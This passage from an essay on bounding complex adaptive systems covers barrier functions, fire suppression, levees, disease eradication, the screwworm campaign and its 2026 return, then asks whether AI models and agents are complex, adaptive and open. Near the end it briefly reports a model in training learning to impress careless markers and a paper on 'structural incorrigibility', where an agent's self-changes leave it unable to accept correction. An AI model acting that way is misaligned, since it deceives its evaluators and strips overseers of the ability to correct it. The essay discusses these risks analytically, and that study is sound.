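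A controller can keep some systems within limits even when it is weaker than the disturbances. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (Das and Yorke, 2015) models a toy economy whose growth rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a chaotic rule. Growth speeds up until the rate passes 0.7, then drops sharply the next year. A rate below 0.5 counts as a crash. Disturbances can shift the rate by up to 0.05 a year. The government sees each disturbance before responding, but can correct the rate by at most 0.04.

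The safe set consists of three short intervals:

| If growth is now between | Next year, after any disturbance, it is between | The government can return it to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.575 and 0.614 | 0.697 and 0.848 | The second or third interval |
| 0.737 and 0.754 | 0.697 and 0.848 | The second or third interval |
| 0.802 and 0.808 | 0.535 and 0.654 | The first interval |

Every rate in the middle column lies within 0.04 of the safe set, so the government can always bring the rate back into the set. Growth never falls below 0.57, and in Das and Yorke's simulations it averages 0.72, compared with 0.59 when the government does nothing. But the government often can't choose which interval the economy will be in, because that depends mainly on the disturbances.

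This works because the rule brings high growth rates back down, whereas in the worked example every deviation grows. It also requires the government to know the rule, which no real government does. The guarantee ends abruptly if the strongest correction falls from 0.04 to below about 0.036, because the whole safe set then vanishes.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function turns a safe set into a condition that a machine can check at every step. It is a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ is never falling at the edge. Modern barrier functions also limit how fast the system may approach the edge. For a system that moves in steps, the condition is

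$$h(x_{n+1}) \ge \alpha\, h(x_n), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall and $\alpha$ is one half, the robot may cover at most half of the remaining distance at each step. From 8 metres away, it can move to 4 metres, then 2, then 1, but it never reaches the wall.

A safety filter applies this condition to each command from the main controller and changes the command as little as possible. For example, the filter allows a route planner's command to move the robot 3 metres forward, but cuts a 6-metre command to 4 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the filter does this regardless of how the main controller works, so a simple filter can supervise a complicated planner.

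If the robot might travel up to half a metre further than its model predicts, the filter needs an extra margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) builds this margin into the condition. The robot's first move can then be at most 3.5 metres, and the robot has to back away whenever it is less than a metre from the wall.

This robot is an easy case because it stops at the end of every step. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, objects that some published demonstrations use only systems of this kind, for which naive geometric limits would have prevented collisions anyway. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which anyone can write down, from a valid one, which the brakes or motors are strong enough to enforce. For the car, distance from the wall is not valid, because it is still 30 metres when it is too late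 to brake. Distance minus braking distance would work.

A valid safe set gets harder to find as systems grow, though this difficulty doesn't prove that none exists. According to *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), finding one is not straightforward for a system with many variables and a controller of limited strength.

### What the guarantee assumes

All guarantees of this kind assume a correct model, a known maximum disturbance, working sensors, and a controller with enough authority to act. Small errors in any of these change the worked example considerably:

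| Change to the example | Bands the controller can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 |
| Disturbances reach 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Deviations grow by 80 per cent a step, not 50 | 1 to 2.5 |
| The sensor is wrong by up to 0.5 | 1.75 to 4 |
| The strongest correction is 2 | 1 to 2 |
| The strongest correction is below 1.5 | None |

Someone who relies on the first row when the third applies will wrongly think a deviation of 3.5 is safe. Checking the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the proof is still correct for the system it describes.

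The assumption that disturbances have a maximum size is often the weakest. If disturbances instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95 per cent are smaller than 1, but any size is possible. While the deviation stays within 2, the controller cancels it completely, so each new deviation equals the latest disturbance. A disturbance exceeds 2 about once in 16,000 steps, so the deviation has about a 47 per cent chance of exceeding 2 at least once within 10,000 steps.

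As the section on openness explained, no controller can keep an error within a fixed limit indefinitely if the disturbances have no maximum size. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) therefore calculate limits on the chance that a system will leave a set of safe states within a fixed number of steps. They test these limits on examples including a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path.

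*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes a 2021 theorem that a system will stay safe forever with probability one if a barrier function meets a certain condition on average. The counterexample is a particle that wanders at random along a line, with no controller. The safe set is everything from zero upwards, and the barrier function $h$ is the particle's position. Because the particle doesn't move in either direction on average, it meets the condition, but sooner or later it wanders below zero. Five other papers had already used the theorem. The paper also proves that safety with probability one is possible if the controller's push grows without limit, and fast enough, as the system nears the edge of the safe set. No real motor can push without limit, and the proof also assumes that disturbances move the system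 gradually instead of making it jump over the edge.

A guarantee can also hold for the wrong variable. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, 2025) shows that a filter can keep $h$ within bounds while another part of the system's state grows without limit. The reservoir's operator could make a similar mistake by keeping the level steady while sending all the surplus to a second reservoir that nobody monitors.

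### When bounding makes a system more fragile

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologists Holling and Meffe argued that something like this happens routinely when people manage nature. Managers at first succeed in holding a variable steady, such as the number of cattle on a range, but ecosystems that vary less become less resilient. In the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), Holling describes how resilience declines gradually until a disturbance that the system could once have absorbed causes a sudden breakdown. In terms of safe sets, the managers keep the system in the middle of the set while the set shrinks. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that management should preserve the important types and ranges of natural variation.

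Their theory is influential, but the evidence for it is uneven. *The Pathology of Command and Control* notes that even the founding works state it informally and inconsistently, which makes it hard to test. The book *Panarchy*, in an extract on AbeBooks, lists failures such as pest control that led to chronic outbreaks and moderate cattle stocking that made dry rangeland more vulnerable to drought. These cases show that bounding can backfire, but not how often it does.

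Fire suppression is one of the better-studied attempts to keep a system within limits. Putting out a fire leaves fuel for the next one, but this takes years to matter. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second, immediate effect. Crews can extinguish mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that still burn are disproportionately severe. If crews put out 80 of 90 mild fires and two of ten severe ones, the number of severe fires falls from ten to eight, but their share of the fires still burning rises from 10 per cent to 44 per cent.

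Kreider and colleagues call this the suppression bias. To isolate it, they simulated millions of fires, running each one under identical weather and fuel conditions with different levels of suppression:

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Time for yearly burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
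| Time for it to double as fuel builds up | 94 years | 19 years |

Under maximum suppression, the share of the average fire's area that burned at high severity more than doubled. Average severity rose as much as it would from about a century of either climate change or fuel build-up without suppression.

The total area burned was still smaller with suppression than without it, and it doubled faster partly because it started from a low level, so these figures don't show that suppression causes more fire. In the Mediterranean simulations in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong, active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent. Kreider and colleagues' model treats every fire separately, so a fire put out in one year leaves no extra fuel for the next. Even without that extra fuel, the model shows that the fires people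 still face are the worst ones. Holling and Meffe's claim that the forest itself becomes more fragile depends on the fuel, which the model varies separately.

The model's pattern resembles the real one. In the United States, crews contain 97 to 99 per cent of fires before they reach 121 hectares, and the largest 1 per cent account for 98 per cent of the area burned. Kreider and colleagues also tested the reverse policy, in which crews let mild fires spread and concentrate on more intense ones that they can still stop. For most levels of dryness and fuel, this policy reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity, even compared with no suppression.

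Levees, the banks that keep rivers off their floodplains, can increase flood damage. In the 1940s, the American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to the way flood protection encourages building on land that can still flood. Suppose a plain floods one year in ten and has houses on it worth \$10 million. If each flood destroys them all, the average loss is \$1 million a year. A levee that reduces floods to one year in a hundred cuts this to \$100,000. But if people feel safe enough to build until the houses are worth \$200 million, the average loss rises to \$2 million a year, and each flood destroys twenty times as much as before.

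Whether a real levee increases losses depends on how much building it attracts. In this example, the average loss increases only if the value of the houses rises more than tenfold. Even then, people may be better off overall, because they gain from living there. The levee holds the river within the limits its designers chose, but it also encourages building that would be damaged if the river exceeded them. A city can reduce this problem by also restricting building on the plain.

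### Strict boundaries with freedom inside

In The Cynefin Co's *Control is key in managing a CAS* (2013), Dave Snowden, who founded a consultancy that applies complexity science to management, argued that a complex system needs more centralised and disciplined control than an ordered one, but of different things. He said managers should control the system's boundaries and the allocation of resources, and leave the small activities inside alone. He compared this to a children's party, where parents set limits, see what the children start doing, and then encourage or discourage it. Snowden was disagreeing with Glenda Eoyang, who works on complexity in human organisations and had written on Twitter that year that the trick in a complex system is to give up control.

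Part of the disagreement is about the word "control". Eoyang took it to imply predicting outcomes, which nobody can do for a party. Snowden meant limiting what can happen, which doesn't require such predictions. In HSD Institute's *Control*, Eoyang agreed that people can deliberately act on a system's constraints, but called Snowden only partly right. Snowden's later Cognitive Edge post, *cynefin st davids day 4 of 5*, says that people can't completely control what happens but can make some outcomes very unlikely. Making an outcome unlikely is bounding, rather than just influence, only if somebody can enforce the limit against every disturbance they expect.

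Snowden supports his view mainly with examples such as banking, where he thinks a lack of controls did obvious harm, but the fire research also fits it quite well. Kreider and colleagues suggest suppressing fires aggressively near buildings and letting mild and moderate ones burn where it is safe. This keeps a strict boundary around what people most want to protect and preserves some natural variation elsewhere. Other boundaries include a barrier of sterile flies that keeps a pest out of a region and limits on which accounts an AI system can use.

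A strict boundary is useful only if the system has enough room to vary safely within it. For fire, that room is shrinking because the climate is getting drier and people keep building houses in places that burn.

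## Elimination and eradication: removing a system from one place or from everywhere

People who keep a system within limits have to go on doing so for as long as the system exists. Occasionally they can get rid of it instead. Suppose each member of a population leaves $R$ descendants in the next generation, and $M$ newcomers arrive from elsewhere. If $N_n$ is the population in generation $n$, then

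$$N_{n+1} = R\,N_n + M$$

Once $N_n$ is zero, only newcomers can restart the population, however fast it used to grow or adapt. People who clear one area have to keep newcomers out until the population is gone everywhere.

### The Dahlem scale

Public health has the most careful vocabulary for this difference. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle gives the five levels that specialists discussed at the Dahlem Workshop in March 1997:

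| Level | What people achieve | Does the effort have to continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A locally acceptable amount of disease | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborn babies |
| Elimination of infection | No infections in a defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
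| Extinction | The agent no longer exists, even in laboratories | No | None |

"Control," the least ambitious aim on this scale, means reducing a disease to a level people will accept and keeping it there. This is much closer to bounding than to absolute control.

Disease and infection have separate levels because people can sometimes prevent an illness without removing its cause. Nobody expects to clear the soil of tetanus bacteria, but vaccinating mothers and cutting umbilical cords with clean blades can prevent every case of tetanus in newborns.

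Not everyone uses the words this way. Health agencies also speak of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem", which can mean something much weaker. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, give the example of leprosy, where the target is less than one case per 10,000 people. A country of 50 million could meet it with almost 5,000 cases. In 1998 Cochi, de Quadros and colleagues, in *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, noted that "elimination" and "eradication" are synonyms in many languages, and suggested replacing the first with "regional eradication". They admitted that the Dahlem participants had considered that phrase contradictory. The Dahlem terms are more useful here because they separate results that need continued effort from results that don't. (The distinction also matters when a company withdraws an AI model that other people have copied.)

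Dowdle lists three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: there is an effective way to interrupt its transmission, a practical test can detect infections capable of spreading, and the agent depends on humans, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. In 1993 an international task force assessed more than 80 diseases and judged six eradicable.

The last condition is not absolute, because people can sometimes treat the other host too. Klepac and colleagues report that oral vaccine eliminated fox rabies from western Europe, although a belt of vaccinated animals is now needed to keep the disease from returning across the border.

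Money and politics matter as much as biology. An eradication campaign costs more than ordinary control in the short term, and a war in one country can spoil the result for everyone. The campaign also has to continue when the disease has become so rare that other illnesses seem more urgent.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

Only two campaigns have reached the fourth level, eradication. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed huge numbers of cattle, was declared eradicated in 2011.

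Neither campaign had to vaccinate every possible host. If one case infects $R_0$ others when nobody is immune, and a share $p$ of the population is immune, then one case infects on average

$$R_E = R_0\,(1-p)$$

others. The disease dies out if $R_E$ stays below 1, so $p$ has to exceed $1 - 1/R_0$. With an $R_0$ of 5, which is within the usual range of estimates for smallpox, the threshold is 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, each case infects half a person on average, and 10,000 cases fall to less than one after 14 rounds of infection. The calculation assumes that immune people are evenly spread. A village with few vaccinated people can keep a disease going even when the national figure is well above the threshold, so smallpox teams also searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them.

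Smallpox suited this approach. It infected only people, almost every case had a recognisable rash, and one dose of vaccine protected for years. Rinderpest suited it less well because wild animals also caught the disease. Klepac and colleagues describe how migrating herds kept reintroducing it to settled cattle, and how a mild form in wildlife was discovered only near the end. Vaccinating cattle was still enough, because the virus couldn't persist for long in wildlife without cattle.

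Both campaigns also had vaccines that tolerated heat, so vaccinators could work far from a refrigerator, and independent centres checked the quality. Their organisers involved local communities and kept changing their methods as field studies came in. They had learned from several expensive failures:

| Campaign | Began | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1907 | Mass treatment made infections lighter but didn't cure them |
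| Yellow fever | 1915 | Monkeys also carried the virus |
| Yaws | Mid-1950s | Organisers stopped the penicillin treatment too early |
| Malaria | 1955 | Parasites resisted the drugs and mosquitoes resisted the insecticides |

The malaria campaign illustrates premise 3, since its methods stopped working because people used them. It also applied a similar plan to very different regions and cost billions of dollars. But the smallpox and rinderpest viruses could evolve too, and both have been eradicated. These two successes refute the claim that nobody can ever remove an adaptive system, though two is not many for more than a century of trying.

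Neither virus is extinct, because laboratories still hold samples. In 1978, the year after the last natural case, smallpox killed a woman in Birmingham, England, who worked in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus.

### The arithmetic of sterile flies

Vaccines protect the host, but people can also interfere with a pest's reproduction. The American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed doing this to the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals and sometimes birds. A female can lay up to 450 eggs at a time on the edge of a wound, and the larvae burrow in within a day (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012, *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*). The larvae from one batch can kill a small animal.

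Males mate repeatedly, but females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that never hatch. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Knipling wrote in 1946 to suggest that geneticists help produce flies that were sterile but otherwise healthy. The geneticist Hermann Muller had already studied the effects of X-rays on fruit flies.

Suppose there are 1 million wild flies, which would multiply fivefold each generation if left alone, and a factory releases 9 million sterile ones each generation. Both groups are half male and half female, and wild females choose between wild and sterile males at random. One male in ten is fertile, so one wild female in ten has offspring. The population multiplies by five times a tenth, and halves. In general, with $W$ wild flies and $S$ sterile ones,

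$$W_{\text{next}} = 5W \times \frac{W}{W+S}$$

| Generation | Wild flies | Sterile flies | Share of wild females with a fertile mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 9,000,000 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 132,000 | 9,000,000 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9,500 | 9,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 9,000,000 | 0.0006% |
| 6 | 0 | | |

The decline speeds up because the factory's output stays the same while the wild population shrinks. An insecticide that killed 90 per cent of the flies in every generation would also halve the population at first, but the rate of decline would stay the same, so getting from a million flies to fewer than one would take 20 generations. The survivors would also be the flies most likely to resist the insecticide.

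The method works only above a certain number of releases. The wild population shrinks if

$$\frac{5W}{W+S} < 1, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad W < \frac{S}{4}$$

With 9 million sterile flies, the threshold is 2.25 million wild flies, so a wild population of 1 million is well below it. With 2 million sterile flies, the threshold is 500,000, and the same population is above it. A third of the females would find a fertile mate, and the population would grow to about 1.7 million in the next generation and 3.8 million in the one after. If a programme releases too few sterile flies, the wild population therefore grows faster each generation.

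Alternatively, if ranchers first used insecticide and treated wounds until only 400,000 wild flies were left, 2 million sterile flies would be enough to eliminate the population in seven generations. This is why Mastrangelo and Welch describe sterile flies as a method to use once the pest is scarce.

Real sterile flies are much less effective than the ones in the example. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, roughly estimate that the releases were 1.7 per cent effective on average. If each sterile fly in the example counted for 1.7 per cent of a wild one, 9 million would have the effect of 153,000, and holding a million wild flies steady would take about 235 million. The method still worked because wild screwworms are sparse and multiply slowly in much of their range.

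### Driving the screwworm south

The screwworm was a serious pest in the southern United States. The Texas Tribune reports that in 1935 it killed 180,000 livestock in fewer than half of Texas's counties. After a successful trial of sterile flies on Curaçao, officials began releasing them in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. They also treated infested animals and restricted the movement of livestock.

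Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, dates eradication from the United States to 1966, but according to Gutierrez and colleagues, the last case that began in the American Southwest occurred in 1982. Officials considered the resident population gone by 1966, but flies kept arriving from Mexico and breeding. Cases in the country rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. *What to know about the New World screwworm fly* (ABC News, 2026) repeats a statement by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that Texas had no case between 1966 and 2026. That can't be literally true, because about 96 per cent of the cases reported in the Southwest between 1962 and 1980 came from Texas.

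On the Dahlem scale, neither date marks eradication, because the fly still lived in South America and parts of the Caribbean.

It is also unclear how much the sterile flies contributed to the American success. Gutierrez and colleagues compared yearly cases with the weather and the number of sterile flies released. Outbreaks tended to follow years that were mild in south Texas and rainy in north-west Mexico. These two factors explained 63 per cent of the variation in cases (on a logarithmic scale), while the number of sterile flies made no detectable difference.

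That comparison probably understates the effect of the sterile flies, because officials used case reports to decide where to release them and so sent more to the places where the problem was worse. Cold winters helped to kill screwworms in Texas, but tropical Mexico and Central America have no such winters, so the weather can't explain the screwworm's disappearance there. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute it to the sterile releases.

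The United States had a good reason to continue the campaign beyond its own territory. Mated females travel much further than males, and sterile males can't undo a mating that has already happened. Suppose 1,000 mated females arrive in a cleared area each generation and each leaves ten offspring. As long as the factory releases 9 million sterile flies, nearly all the daughters mate with sterile males, and the population stays at about 10,000 but never reaches zero. If the releases stop, it passes 1.5 million within three generations.

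Pushing the fly south reduced arrivals and shortened the line to defend. The campaign moved through Mexico in the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s. The University of Georgia's *The US Has a Plan to Combat Screwworm* dates elimination as far south as Panama to 2006. The whole effort cost more than \$750 million. After that, a factory in Panama supplied sterile flies for a barrier at the Darien Gap, the rainforest on the border with Colombia, which is far narrower than the US-Mexico border.

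Some flies got past the barrier, but for years people contained them. In 2016, for example, the screwworm reached the Florida Keys and infested deer, but the outbreak was small and short-lived.

### How the screwworm came back

In July 2023 Panama declared an emergency after a surge of cases in livestock. By the end of 2024 the fly had spread through Central America to southern Mexico. Scientific American's *Flesh-Eating ‘Screwworm’ Parasites Are Headed to the U.S* puts the distance at some 1,400 miles in about two years. The fly can complete its life cycle in about 20 days, so it advanced roughly 60 kilometres per generation. Gutierrez and colleagues report that females in warm, humid places with plenty of animals usually disperse about three kilometres, although the wind can carry them much further in dry country. Lorries carrying cattle therefore probably account for much of the spread.

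That fits the explanations of the breach. Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Of cattle and humans*, blame illegal cattle trading and ranching, together with reduced monitoring and interrupted supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Emory University also cites the illegal trade and says the pandemic disrupted the production of sterile flies. Frias and colleagues mention that insects have become resistant to insecticides, but they don't suggest that screwworms have evolved a way around sterile males. The breach seems to have come from human adaptation, since smugglers had good reason to avoid the inspections that protected the barrier.

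The first American case was a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. The USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) announced it on 3 June 2026 in *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. Planes were already dropping 4 million sterile flies a week in the area. Officials added release chambers on the ground, restricted animal movement within 20 kilometres, and set more traps.

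At first this seemed to work:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed US animal cases so far |
|---|---|
| End of June | 30 |
| End of July | 44 |
| End of August | 48 |
| 7 October | About 52 |
| 29 October | About 75 |
| 6 November | 116 |
| 12 November | 128 |

The figures up to August come from KSL, and those for October and 6 November come from Gibbs, with the approximate ones calculated from the increases Gibbs gives. The last is from Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*. In late August the USDA reopened an Arizona port to Mexican cattle, and in September Texas lifted restrictions around some earlier cases, according to APHIS's *Current Status*. The total then more than doubled in a month. Cases kept rising during November, and Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected*, reported on 2 December that Texas, New Mexico and Arizona all had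 detections and restrictions on moving livestock.

These numbers are minimums, because nobody inspects most wild deer and some ranchers may not report what they find. They are still small beside the outbreak further south, where Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people by October. But a low count one year does not guarantee a low count the next, as the jump in cases between 1971 and 1972 shows.

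The main difficulty is producing enough sterile flies to satisfy Knipling's arithmetic. The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said in June that beating the fly back would take 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, and that the only factory in the hemisphere produced 100 million. A second factory opened that month in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, but *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) still reported a shortage at the end of November.

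KSL states that the original campaign released 500 million flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s, but it did not always release that many. Gutierrez and colleagues quote a report that gives an average of 135 million a week for a period in 1971 when the wild population was growing despite the releases. If that figure is right, 100 million a week is fewer than the number that failed to prevent the campaign's worst outbreak, and today's flies also have to cover Mexico and Central America.

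The region once had more capacity to produce sterile flies. East Foundation's *A U.S. Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back* (2026) reports that the two countries closed their joint commission to save money after the fly had gone, and that its old factory in Chiapas was no longer available when the barrier failed. Keeping an idle factory ready for twenty years would have looked wasteful for most of that time. But some experts think the commission could have saturated the area with sterile flies as soon as the screwworm began moving north in 2023. They may be right, since there were far fewer wild flies then and so fewer sterile ones would have been needed.

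### Polio's last strongholds

Polio is closer to eradication than the screwworm, but it has been close for a long time. Klepac and colleagues report that cases fell by more than 99 per cent after the global campaign began in 1988. By 2013 the wild virus was endemic in only three countries, down from over a hundred, and the campaign had cost more than \$9 billion. Nigeria has since eliminated the wild virus, which leaves Afghanistan and Pakistan.

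Progress against polio in Afghanistan has reversed. The country had confirmed 42 cases of wild polio in 2026 by 23 October, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities attribute the rise to large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits the authorities because it places the source of the problem abroad.

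Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 42 cases suggest something like 8,400 infections, mostly in people who had no reason to think they were ill. A smallpox team could go from house to house looking for people with the rash, but a polio team has to vaccinate nearly every child in the area or test the sewage.

The oral polio vaccine also complicates eradication. It is cheap and easy to give, but it contains a weakened live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse as it spreads among unvaccinated children. It takes several doses and works less well where children have many other gut infections. People with damaged immune systems can shed the virus for a long time. Some parents refuse the vaccine, and attackers have threatened health workers.

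People have overcome all of these obstacles in nearly every other country, and none of them makes eradication impossible, but they make the last cases much more expensive than the earlier ones. Klepac and colleagues call this stage the endgame, when the effort is too intense to keep up indefinitely. If the organisers gave up on the last two countries, the virus would have many opportunities to return to the others.

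### Clearing islands

Removing mammals from islands has a much better record. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates, mostly mammals such as rats, cats and goats, from 998 islands. About 88 per cent of the attempts succeeded. (Biologists call this eradication, but by the Dahlem definitions it is elimination, since rats are in no danger of disappearing from the world.)

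A removal works if the method can reach every animal and kill them faster than they breed, and if no others arrive. On islands, the sea prevents most arrivals. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, glaciers also divided the rats into separate populations, so helicopters could drop poisoned bait on one part of the island at a time, over several years, without rats moving back in from the other parts. Surveyors found no rats left, and the island's managers declared it clear in 2018.

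The success rate overstates the odds for hard cases, because people mostly attempt islands where they expect to succeed, many of them small. A single pair of survivors can also repopulate an island. On Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, a large and carefully planned operation in 2021 failed to kill every mouse, and the mice multiplied again.

Managers can completely remove a species from a place and still be unable to predict or control how the rest of the ecosystem responds. After Australian officials cleared the last cats from Macquarie Island around 2000, rabbits increased and stripped the vegetation from many slopes. Ecologists disagree about how much of this the cats' removal caused, because a virus that had kept rabbit numbers down was also becoming less effective. A later campaign removed the rabbits, rats and mice from the island.

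### Keeping a place clear

Newcomers don't always restart a population. If each case of a disease infects $R_E$ others and $R_E$ is below 1, an imported case leads on average to

$$\frac{1}{1-R_E}$$

cases in total, including itself, before the chain dies out. Suppose one case of measles infects 15 people when nobody is immune. With 95 per cent of people immune, $R_E$ is 0.75, and each imported case leads to about four. With 90 per cent immune, $R_E$ is 1.5, and one traveller can start an epidemic.

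People can protect a cleared area by stopping new arrivals or by keeping the area unsuitable for growth. The second approach can be surprisingly durable. Klepac and colleagues cite evidence that countries that eliminate malaria usually stay free of it, even though travellers keep bringing it back. Better housing and health care may have lowered transmission permanently, in which case these countries don't need to stop every infected traveller at the border.

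By contrast, a population becomes more vulnerable to measles while the disease is absent. Children who miss their vaccinations don't catch it either, so the number of people without immunity grows. Parents also worry less about a disease they never see. Large outbreaks followed quiet periods in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009. The screwworm's former range has also become more vulnerable, because it has more cattle than before and ranchers who have never had to check a newborn calf for maggots. Warmer winters will make the range even more suitable for the fly. Gutierrez and colleagues expect more frequent and severe outbreaks by the middle of the century if the fly re-establishes itself.

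Removing the screwworm everywhere would end the need for a barrier. The savings could be large. Mastrangelo and Welch cite an estimate of \$1.7 billion in annual losses in Brazil alone, more than twice the cost of clearing North and Central America. But geography helped the earlier campaign. Cold winters helped in the north, and the land narrows toward Panama, so each advance south left a shorter front to defend. South of Panama the land widens again, and much of it is warm enough for the fly all year.

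## Whether AI systems are complex, adaptive and open

Economies, forests and screwworm populations are complex, adaptive and open. Whether AI systems are too depends on whether "the system" means a trained model, an agent that uses the model, or all the agents, users and firms that affect one another.

| System | Complex? | Adaptive? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with fixed weights | Yes | No | Only through its input |
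| Agent with memory and tools | Yes | Yes, through its memory | As far as its tools reach |
| Population of agents, users and firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A trained model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network. It turns input text into output text through a calculation that depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The developer then usually freezes the weights and releases the model.

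Such a model is complex. Each step of the calculation is simple arithmetic, but people generally can't work out from the weights how the model will answer a new question. As with rule 110, they have to run it. Kolt and colleagues point out that a model's average behaviour is easier to predict than the details. The standard measure of error in training falls quite smoothly as models get larger and train on more data, but particular abilities can appear unexpectedly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, while smaller models with a similar structure could not.

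A model with fixed weights isn't adaptive in the strict sense. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction is added to the text the model is processing and can affect the rest of the conversation. But the weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without it. In the notation of the first section, the correction changes the state $X$ but not the structure $Y$.

During training, a model's weights change in response to its own output. If a developer rewards answers that impress a careless marker, the model may learn to impress careless markers. So premise 3 can apply to a model in training even though it doesn't apply to the finished one.

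The finished model is open only through its input. In a laboratory, the developer can choose every input and rerun the same copy as often as needed, but once the public can use the model, users choose the inputs.

### An agent with memory and tools

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that distinguishes an agent from a plain model. The agent plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the result, and repeats.

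If the agent also keeps notes between tasks, it is adaptive in the strict sense. Suppose an agent that books travel finds that one airline's website rejects the company's credit card, and makes a note to use a different airline. It will behave differently next month, although its weights haven't changed, because its notes are now part of the structure that determines how it acts.

This kind of adaptation is much easier to undo than drug resistance in bacteria, because the notes are usually in a file that the agent's owner can read, correct or delete. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent can also change how it learns, including which changes to itself it accepts. Such an agent might keep following its existing rules but lose the ability to learn from new corrections. The paper calls this "structural incorrigibility"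 and stresses that it can happen without any wish to resist. An owner who has kept an earlier copy could restore it after noticing the problem, but the problem is hard to notice while the agent still follows its old rules.

An agent's openness depends largely on its permissions. An agent that can read only one folder is barely more open than the model inside it, while one that browses the web may come across a page written to mislead it. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings to pose less severe risks. However, an agent that can't reach anything isn't very useful.

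### A population of agents, users and firms

A population of agents and people can be adaptive even if every model in it is fixed, because users change their habits and firms replace one model with another. Kolt and colleagues describe several feedback loops of this kind. An algorithm's forecast of house prices may change those prices if sellers rely on it, and the new prices then affect its next forecast. Text written by one model ends up on the internet and in the training data of later models, which may repeat its errors. Regulators are part of the system too, as Paz argues.

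A group of agents can also behave differently from what each agent's behaviour would suggest. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents each had to send a job to one of two services. Service A could handle six jobs and service B two, but the agents didn't know this and couldn't see one another's choices. They all received the same report that A had recently completed a job. This led all nine to choose A, which was reasonable for each agent individually, but together they completed only six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81 per cent and B otherwise, some would usually have chosen B, and the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

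### Steinhardt's argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, whose weights and layers adjust to their surroundings and to one another. He concluded that the usual engineering methods would not be enough to make them safe. He compared networks with traffic, ecosystems, financial markets and cultures, in which straightforward attempts at control have unintended results. For example, a park may introduce a predator to reduce an invasive species, but the predator may also eat native animals.

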